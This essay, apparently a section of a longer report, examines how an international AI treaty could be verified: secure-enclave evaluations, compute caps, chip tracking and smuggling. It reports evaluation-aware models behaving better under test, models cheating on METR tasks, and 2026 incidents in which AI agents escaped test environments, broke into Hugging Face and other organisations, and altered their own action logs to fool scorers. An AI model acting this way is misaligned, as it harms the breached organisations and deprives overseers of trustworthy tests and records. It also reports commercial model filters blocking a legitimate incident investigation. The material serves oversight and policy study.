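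Evaluations can also go wrong before anyone looks at the score. If B submits a weaker model than the one it deploys, the result is accurate for the submitted model but doesn't show how the deployed one behaves. B could also test many versions of a model and report only the most harmless one. Developers have done something similar on public rankings, where they want a high score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on one popular ranking and published the top scorer.

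The usual way to check that the tested model is the one on B's servers is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a model's file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. If the two hashes match, the models are the same. But someone whom A trusts has to compute the second hash on B's servers, which is a problem of monitoring data centers rather than testing. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors have to identify which models, data and code a party used.

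Even when hashes match, parties could still disagree on some points. Developers update their models often, so a treaty would have to specify which changes require a new test. The same file may also achieve more after release than it did in the test if users give it better tools or more time to work. No experiment between rival states has yet tested these engineering arguments.

### Did the test run faithfully and in confidence?

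B will not want to hand over a valuable model, and A will not want to reveal its test questions, partly because B could train the model on them. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested a solution with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a test run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software inside, which lets outsiders confirm what is running. The side with the model and the side with the test questions each first supplied a mock version of their secret. A researcher used these to write the evaluation code, which both sides reviewed and approved. The enclave then received the actual model and questions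 over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The pilot used public stand-ins for secrets. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including just over a minute for the transfer and computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation, and notes that Anthropic could see the evaluation code. The researcher could also see the model's design. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. The pilot therefore showed that two organizations could agree on such a test within half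 an hour when neither was putting real secrets at risk.

The 2026 test in *Double Blind Evals* did involve secrets, since the evaluators ran unpublished safety questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses.

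The 2026 system also lets each side hide part of its code from the other, as long as the hidden part uses only approved functions that cannot send data out. Anyone can rebuild most of the enclave's software from public source code and check that its hash matches. The party that hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. In a treaty, B could therefore stop a test that was going badly, but A would see that B had stopped it.

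A would still have to trust somebody. Trask, Messing and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, write that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. In their test Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the chip manufacturers not to help it. That is a reasonable assumption in a commercial test, but under a treaty China would have to believe that American chip firms were not helping the US government, and the United States would have to believe the same of Chinese firms if the enclave ran on their chips. Confidential testing has therefore been demonstrated between cooperative organizations but not between rivals. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on such methods, including for cases where national security requires secrecy.

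### Does the result measure the danger?

Even a perfect enclave would accurately record a misleading score. Whether scores can be trusted is the least settled part of the evaluation problem, and recent results suggest that they can be either too high or too low.

One reason is that models increasingly recognize tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI followed a model through an experimental training run. The share of cases in which its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent at the start to 20.6 percent by the end. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, which is evidence that this awareness changes behavior. The score then describes how a model behaves under observation rather than how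 it behaves afterwards, which is what the treaty is meant to govern.

The figure of 20.6 percent comes from tests of a model's conduct, not of its ability to help build a weapon, and it counts only cases where the model expressed awareness of being tested. Its effect on a treaty would depend on which runs the model recognizes. If a dangerous model hides its ability whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes one run in five at random, an inspectorate could probably catch it by repeating the test. If the model instead recognizes every run of one particular test and none of another, repeating the first test would not help.

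Evaluations are also hard to score when models cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when attempts in which the model cheated were counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, when they were counted as successes. Neither choice is obviously right for a treaty, because a model that cheats may lack the skill to do the task or may have found an easier way to pass.

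Suppose the treaty required special controls for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. With the same model and tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the limit under one scoring rule and far above it under another. B would argue for the first rule and A for the second. The negotiators would have to agree in advance on how to score cheating and make that rule part of the obligation.

Tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Language models do well on written biology questions, which has raised fears that they could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices. Some could use language models and the others only the internet, and all attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a process for producing a virus. Of those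 with language models, 5.2 percent completed the process, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

This offers limited reassurance, because only about nine people finished in total, too few to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that novices with a language model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants used models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. Still, a treaty that restricted models based on written biology scores would probably restrict some that gave novices little practical help.

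A trial of this kind measures the danger much more directly than a written test. But it takes months, a laboratory and many volunteers, so an inspectorate could hardly repeat it before every release. The inspectorate would have to rely on quicker tests and run an occasional trial to check how well those tests predict practical results.

### A noisy evaluation beside a compute check

Supporters of layering could reply that even quite a poor evaluation can be worth having, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to those of the compute check. In the earlier example, a compute check that catches 60 percent of violations and an independent evaluation that catches 40 percent together catch 76 percent.

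Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper about AI systems that write and test software, gives a formula for what happens when the mistakes are related. Applied to two treaty checks, it is

chance that both miss = (average miss rate of one × average miss rate of the other) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same violations. Determined violators are an obvious cause, because they try to evade both checks. Suppose that half of all violators are careful and half are careless. The compute check misses 60 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones, and the evaluation misses 90 and 30 percent. The averages are still 40 and 60 percent. But both checks miss 54 percent of careful violators and 6 percent of careless ones. That is 30 percent overall, compared with the 24 percent that independence predicts, so the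 covariance is 6 percentage points.

Combined detection is therefore 70 percent instead of 76, which is still better than the 60 percent from the compute check alone. So a weaker form of the reply holds without complete independence, because an evaluation improves detection unless it fails on every violation that the compute check misses. Against the careful violators, who are the ones A should worry about most, the evaluation adds only 6 points, from 40 to 46 percent.

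But unrelated errors are not enough, because an evaluation also has to flag dangerous models more often than safe ones. Suppose inspectors flagged 40 percent of all models by drawing lots. Their errors would be unrelated to the power meter's, and they would "detect" 40 percent of violations. But they would also flag 40 percent of honest developers, so A would learn nothing from a pass. The table assumes, as before, that A begins with a 5 percent suspicion, and that the compute check raises no false alarms.

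| Evaluation used beside the compute check | Chance of a violation if both find nothing |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Independent, no false alarms | 1.2% |
| Independent, flags 10% of safe models | 1.4% |
| Related errors, as with careful violators, no false alarms | 1.6% |
| Drawing lots | 2.1% |

How related the errors are depends on why the evaluation fails. If the test designers overlooked a skill and a power meter happened to be faulty, there is no reason to expect the two failures to coincide, and the multiplication formula is a fair guide. The formula is a poor guide if B deliberately understates a training run and also trains the model to behave well in tests. Trigger dependence makes the problem worse, since the evaluation may not take place if the compute check misses the run.

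Some of these errors are also systematic rather than random. When a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, the results are skewed in one direction. Inspectors can reduce random noise by averaging over many tests, but the skew remains, so the wrong answer looks more precise.

Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence instead of assuming it, by planting known flaws and comparing the rate at which they escape with the rate expected if the checks were independent. A and B could adapt this by staging violations in a test cluster and counting how often both checks miss them. They would need about 400 staged violations to distinguish a joint miss rate of 30 percent from one of 24 percent with reasonable confidence. The inspectorate would have to keep the scenarios secret and change them regularly, because a state that knew them could prepare.

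## Measurements of compute limits and hidden chips

Compute checks avoid the scoring disputes that come with evaluations, since different inspectors would all calculate that 10,000 H100s running for 290 days do about 10²⁶ operations. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Researchers have tried to measure both problems, usually with very little data.

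### How quickly a cap loosens

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability as model designs, training methods and data improve. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at a cap of F can reach the ability that would have needed F × rᵗ when the treaty began. The main estimates of r range from about 2, at which a cap limits ability for years, to about 60, at which it does so for only months.

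The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a set test score falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The data covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and it ends before developers began training models to reason at length. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other sources that give a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but one of them is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

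A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 / 0.168)).

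k is estimated from twelve models, four in each of three Llama families. The estimated rate is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where a rate of 1 means that a cap does not loosen at all.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgment, gives a factor of nearly 60.

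Each line is based on at most eight models, and some on only two. The individual rates range from 2 to about 30,000. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute relative to their ability. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44, and the commenter withdrew the point about the two models. Their views ended up fairly close, since both thought 3 was too low for this kind of progress. The author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

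Applied to the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft, the estimates give very different results:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches after three years | Time until 1,000 chips can do the work of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 months |
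| MIRI, median | 16× | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 months |

At 6× a year, a developer who obeyed this strict cap for three years could match a run that broke the imagined agreement's much looser cap of 10²⁶.

The last row cannot be taken literally, because a million H100s would need about 17 years for a run of that size, and nobody can catch up with a model that does not exist yet. MIRI measured how fast followers reach a level that someone else has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an early example in which distillation preserved 97 percent of a model's ability with 3 percent of the compute.

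So the right rate for a treaty depends on what it is meant to prevent. If dangerous models already exist when the treaty starts, B only has to catch up, and a rate of 16 or more may apply until it does. If the treaty is meant to stop anyone from going beyond the current frontier, B has nobody to copy and the lower rates are more relevant. The newsletter's author, who worked on some of the earlier estimates, guesses an overall rate of about 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy.

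### Whether a cap slows its own drift

These estimates all come from a period when developers kept increasing their compute. A treaty would stop that growth, which might also slow the drift.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved the same modest fraction of compute at every size, and together they reduced compute by less than a factor of 10. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The older design needed 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend continues to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together account for 88 percent of the gains since 2012,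 measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more as training runs get larger.

By this estimate, the rate was about 2.1× a year for developers who kept scaling up. For small runs, the total gain over eleven years was less than 100-fold, or no more than about 1.5× a year. After three years at 2.1×, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of that period. At 1.5×, it would match a run of only 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap that stopped the scaling might therefore remain effective for much longer than the table suggests.

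Relying on this would be a mistake. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to leading models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. Under a cap, they would have strong reason to look for methods that work below it. Epoch AI's article notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

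### What a training total leaves out

A cap on training compute can also become less effective even if pre-training gets no more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Combined with three years of progress at 3× a year, that would let a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap match one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's figures already include later stages of training, so applying the tenfold gain to them would count it twice. Nobody knows the yearly rate of progress in these later stages, because developers publish too little about the compute they use.

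Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, so the ban on larger modifications in Scher and colleagues' draft would not cover it.

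Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. The training total doesn't include this compute. Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous task takes a great deal of compute to run, only large clusters can do it, and inspectors may already be watching those. But a training cap gives no protection against an existing model if the task takes little compute. Barnett adds that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

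Distributed training splits one run among several sites. The total number of operations stays the same, but no single site looks large enough to matter. Ignoring losses from slow connections, 625 sites with 16 H100s each would equal a cluster of 10,000, and each would be small enough to go unmonitored under Scher and colleagues' draft. This is the earlier problem of small violations adding up, but with hundreds of them instead of two.

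Barnett reports that leading companies and smaller groups were still publishing more efficient methods for distributed training in 2026. He raises the possibility that a dangerous model could be trained across small permitted clusters, but does not claim that anyone has done it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a treaty to make this method more attractive. Without a treaty, developers prefer a few large data centers for convenience, but a violator would accept some inconvenience to stay hidden.

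### Finding chips that nobody declared

As the required cluster shrinks, it also becomes harder to find. The most concrete evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every sampled facility above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

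Four facilities are far too few to establish a detection rate. A program that found half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also give a physical reason to expect a limit near that size, which is that the cooling equipment at smaller facilities is more ordinary.

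| Size in H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks | Estimated data centers worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | Small outdoor condensers beside a container | Similar units are on 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

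The counts include only known data centers, and a violator could put its chips in a building that nobody had listed as one. Even visiting the 1,325 known sites would take inspectors more than three and a half years at one site a day.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, mainly covers much larger sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It found satellite images useful for checking construction against company announcements. But the images cannot show the chips inside a building, and smaller data centers in existing buildings may have no clear visual signature. Most of the features the study describes come from American sites and may differ elsewhere. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, operators may put electrical substations indoors because of the heat, so an analyst looking for outdoor ones could miss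 them.

Electricity records offer a partly separate check because AI chips draw a high, steady load. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the records miss any site with its own generator. Network traffic is even less helpful because the heavy communication in a training run takes place inside the cluster, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

Another approach is to trace chips from the manufacturer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million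 unaccounted for.

Tracing 78 percent of all chips from public sources falls far short of the precision a treaty would need. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would hold only one in every 2,000 chips, and a million missing chips could fill 100 such clusters. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips.

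These figures describe facilities whose owners were mostly not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners actively hid their sites, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. This technical judgment about what might escape detection does not include a probability that a search would fail.

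### Smuggling as a test of supply controls

American export controls are closer to a field test, because smugglers do try to hide their activity. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024. The median estimate is 140,000 chips, which would have supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 percent.

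The estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. On the other, smugglers set up cloud companies as fronts, buy larger lots directly from manufacturers or server builders, and send some of them on. The inputs come partly from reported cases, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Just over four such orders would reach the low end of the estimate.

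The researchers also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. That seems to support the median estimate, but sellers may exaggerate their stock. The news reports used in the simulation also rely partly on interviews with sellers. CNAS calls the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

Authorities have caught some suspected smugglers, including three people Singapore arrested in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. But calculating the probability of detection from such cases requires knowing how many shipments got through, and estimates of that number differ by more than a factor of ten. Enforcement was also weak. The likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the annual enforcement budget of the US agency responsible for export controls.

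Even the low estimate matters for a strict treaty, because 10,000 smuggled H100s gathered in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

The comparison with a treaty is imperfect. China had no duty to enforce the American controls, whereas a treaty partner acting in good faith could police its own importers, and one acting in bad faith could give smugglers official protection. The controls also did not track each chip to its final location. CNAS proposed requiring companies to notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, and said chips should be able to verify their location. The smuggling therefore shows that chips can be diverted despite export licenses when nobody tracks them afterward, but it is weaker evidence against the continuous tracking, from factory to monitored data center, in the treaty proposals.

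### Which remedies restore detection

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the cap. To keep the same models out of reach for three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² if progress is 3× a year, or to 4.6 × 10²¹ if it is 6×. Inspectors could enforce the lower cap in declared data centers by stopping runs that used to be legal, but lowering it wouldn't help them find hidden runs. At the chip speed assumed in the imagined agreement, sixteen H100s could complete a run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in about 67 days and one of 4.6 × 10²¹ in just over eight, and almost nobody could find training that small.

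Restrictions on research only delay algorithmic progress, though possibly by years. If they cut the rate from 3× to 1.5× a year, the cluster needed for a given model would take 5.7 years to shrink from 10,000 chips to 1,000, instead of 25 months. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so a late restriction would leave in place whatever methods researchers had already found.

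Limits on connections between chips can restore one kind of detection. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not exchange data quickly enough to take part efficiently in a larger training run, so inspectors would have less need to work out what each chip was doing. For clusters too small to monitor, Barnett suggests limiting total memory and, if that fails, lowering the cap on their size or searching for suspicious internet traffic. A capable violator might disguise the traffic, and inspectors cannot enforce connection limits on hardware they have never seen.

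Chip accounts help more against hidden chips, because they can show that chips are missing even if nobody knows where they went. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training can make many sites act as one. Tracking is also practical for new chips because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips sold before tracking began are still the weak point.

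A could not locate the building from a gap in the accounts alone, so it would still need intelligence or a whistleblower. CNAS wants rewards for people who report illegal chip exports, modeled on a US program for securities fraud that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A technician who reported a secret government site in B would take a much greater risk than informants in that program, whom the US protects.

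These checks do add up, because they cover the same route and fail for mostly different reasons. Suppose chip accounts have a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, and human sources have a 30 percent chance. If the two are independent, the combined chance is 58 percent. But a cluster of 1,000 chips leaves a smaller gap in the accounts and employs fewer people who might talk. If each chance fell to 10 percent, the combined chance would be 19 percent. Algorithmic progress thus weakens both checks by letting a smaller cluster do the same work, and by Gan's reasoning A may also have less time to respond.

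The order in which governments act therefore matters. Barnett recommends that they identify existing stockpiles now, require location tracking on the next generation of chips, and steer small buyers toward renting computing power from large data centers instead of owning the hardware. Tracking could begin before any treaty exists, and chips sold before it begins would be much harder to account for later.

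## Incidents and national enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on hidden chips comes from facilities whose owners were not hiding any. In 2026, AI models from several American companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. These incidents gave more direct evidence of who notices when an AI system does something forbidden, and how long they take to notice.

These incidents were failures by companies, not treaty violations by states. The companies had not planned the break-ins, and they helped investigate them. A government that cheated on a treaty would try to hide it, so checks on compliance would probably be slower than the ones described here.

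### Who noticed, and when

The largest incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the platform's systems. Hugging Face's own automated monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not name the model. The company had not yet identified it, but had already reported the attack to the police.

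OpenAI was slower to notice. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to trace the attack to the company's own agents. They told Hugging Face on July 20 (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*), and OpenAI told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

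The company had missed earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. A field trial of the tool alone would have counted this as a success because the tool worked, but under a treaty it would count as a miss because nobody responded in time.

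In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had found the breach by August 12, while searching back through billions of runs, but did not email the agency responsible until September 10. Its staff saw the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the problem on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on September 19. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes.

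OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, starting on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, that left test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27. It initially reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

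Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, but Google told the public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the breaches, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the breaches because they had caused no harm. A spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Until the public disclosure, Google had been one of the few AI laboratories with no disclosed lapse, as Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, but that record was not a sign of better security.

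| Incident | Date in 2026 | First to notice | Delay | Checks that worked or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | The victim | 9 days until OpenAI knew | The victim's monitoring worked. OpenAI's staff had dismissed an alarm. |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI | Up to 55 days until OpenAI knew, 29 more until it told Australia | A search of old records worked. Live monitoring and the agency's defenses failed. |
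| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest, then 3 days until it notified the victims | A search of old records worked. Nobody had confirmed that the test machines were offline. |
| Google's three breaches | May | Apparently Irregular | Two to three months until Google knew, about seven weeks more until the public did | The tester's warning worked. Public disclosure needed a journalist. |

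### How the same checks would work on a state

In three of the four rows, the developer or a firm working with it made the discovery. Those are the people a government cheating on a treaty could most easily silence. If B's military had run the agent that entered the Medicare portal, nobody would have sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

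Victims are harder for B to control, but they often miss breaches. Of the four whose own detection is on record (Hugging Face, the Australian agency and the two organizations that Anthropic first reached), only Hugging Face noticed. The sample is tiny and leaves out every breach that nobody has found, so the true share of victims that notice may well be lower. Hugging Face also had much more to notice. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and its records contained more than 17,000 events, whereas all three of Anthropic's incidents came from six test runs.

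Log audits that would support a ban on certain uses could miss incidents as rare as those six runs. An inspector who read a random 1 percent of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of drawing any of the six, and one who read 10 percent would have had a 47 percent chance. Anthropic found the six because it searched every run and knew what to look for. Such searches can be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to review its records for similar incidents.

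Logs are useful only if the audited system cannot change them. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents had put a lot of work into altering the records of their own actions, according to Forlini. The changes were meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, but an inspector would have read the same false records. Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another". The multiplication formula depends on the same condition, which OpenAI had failed to meet inside its own network.

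The outside testing firm, Irregular, was also a shared weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents connected to its tests, although the attack on Hugging Face was a separate matter. Because all four companies had hired the same firm, they did not have four independent checks. Irregular described the problem as the same in each case, which makes these incidents a common-cause failure.

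The link between the companies also helped expose the breaches. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on July 27, and Irregular warned all the affected laboratories in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The timing suggests one discovery led to the next. If so, Hugging Face's monitoring indirectly exposed breaches at companies that had never heard of one another. Such chains are an advantage of having many observers, but they depend on people passing on bad news.

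Whether such delays are tolerable depends on the obligation. If A learned of a training run at the imagined agreement's cap 84 days after it started, a run on 10,000 H100s would still have about 200 days left, but a run on 40,000 would already have finished. An attack on a hospital might last a weekend, as the one on Hugging Face did, and detecting it months later would help only with repairing the damage and assigning blame.

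Even assigning blame may be difficult. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, but it learned who was responsible from OpenAI. A state in OpenAI's position could have stayed silent, and A would then have known that it had been attacked but not by whom.

### When one layer gets in the way of another

OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards for these tests to see what the models could do without them. Anthropic believes its normal safeguards would have blocked the break-ins, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about detection in its technical report. So a treaty's evaluation obligation could create the kind of danger that its use obligation is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case from August, in which the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions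 online during the institute's own tests. Better isolation would reduce this risk, but requiring more tests would create more chances for isolation to fail.

Safeguards also hampered the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can run on their own machines. An inspectorate that relied on AI tools would need to have an exemption from such filters in place before an incident.

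OpenAI gave two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The warnings from May and June fell outside that period, and the public learned of them from OpenAI's own report. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. An inspector with that much access could probably establish what had happened, but the access would expose many of the developer's secrets.

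### The laws that would carry a treaty

A treaty binds governments, so its evaluation and use obligations would reach companies mainly through national law. If country B signed the treaty but its regulator never opened a case, B's companies would be bound in law but not in practice. Existing laws vary widely in strength, and several have barely taken effect.

| Jurisdiction | What it can require of developers | Position in December 2026 |
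|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents, access for testing, fixes or withdrawal of a model, and fines | Powers over general-purpose models in force since August |
| New York | Safety plans and incident reports, with fines | RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| China | Compliance with rules on services offered to the public | Service rules binding, wider safety framework not |
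| United States, White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors, by promise | Signed in September, with no legal force |

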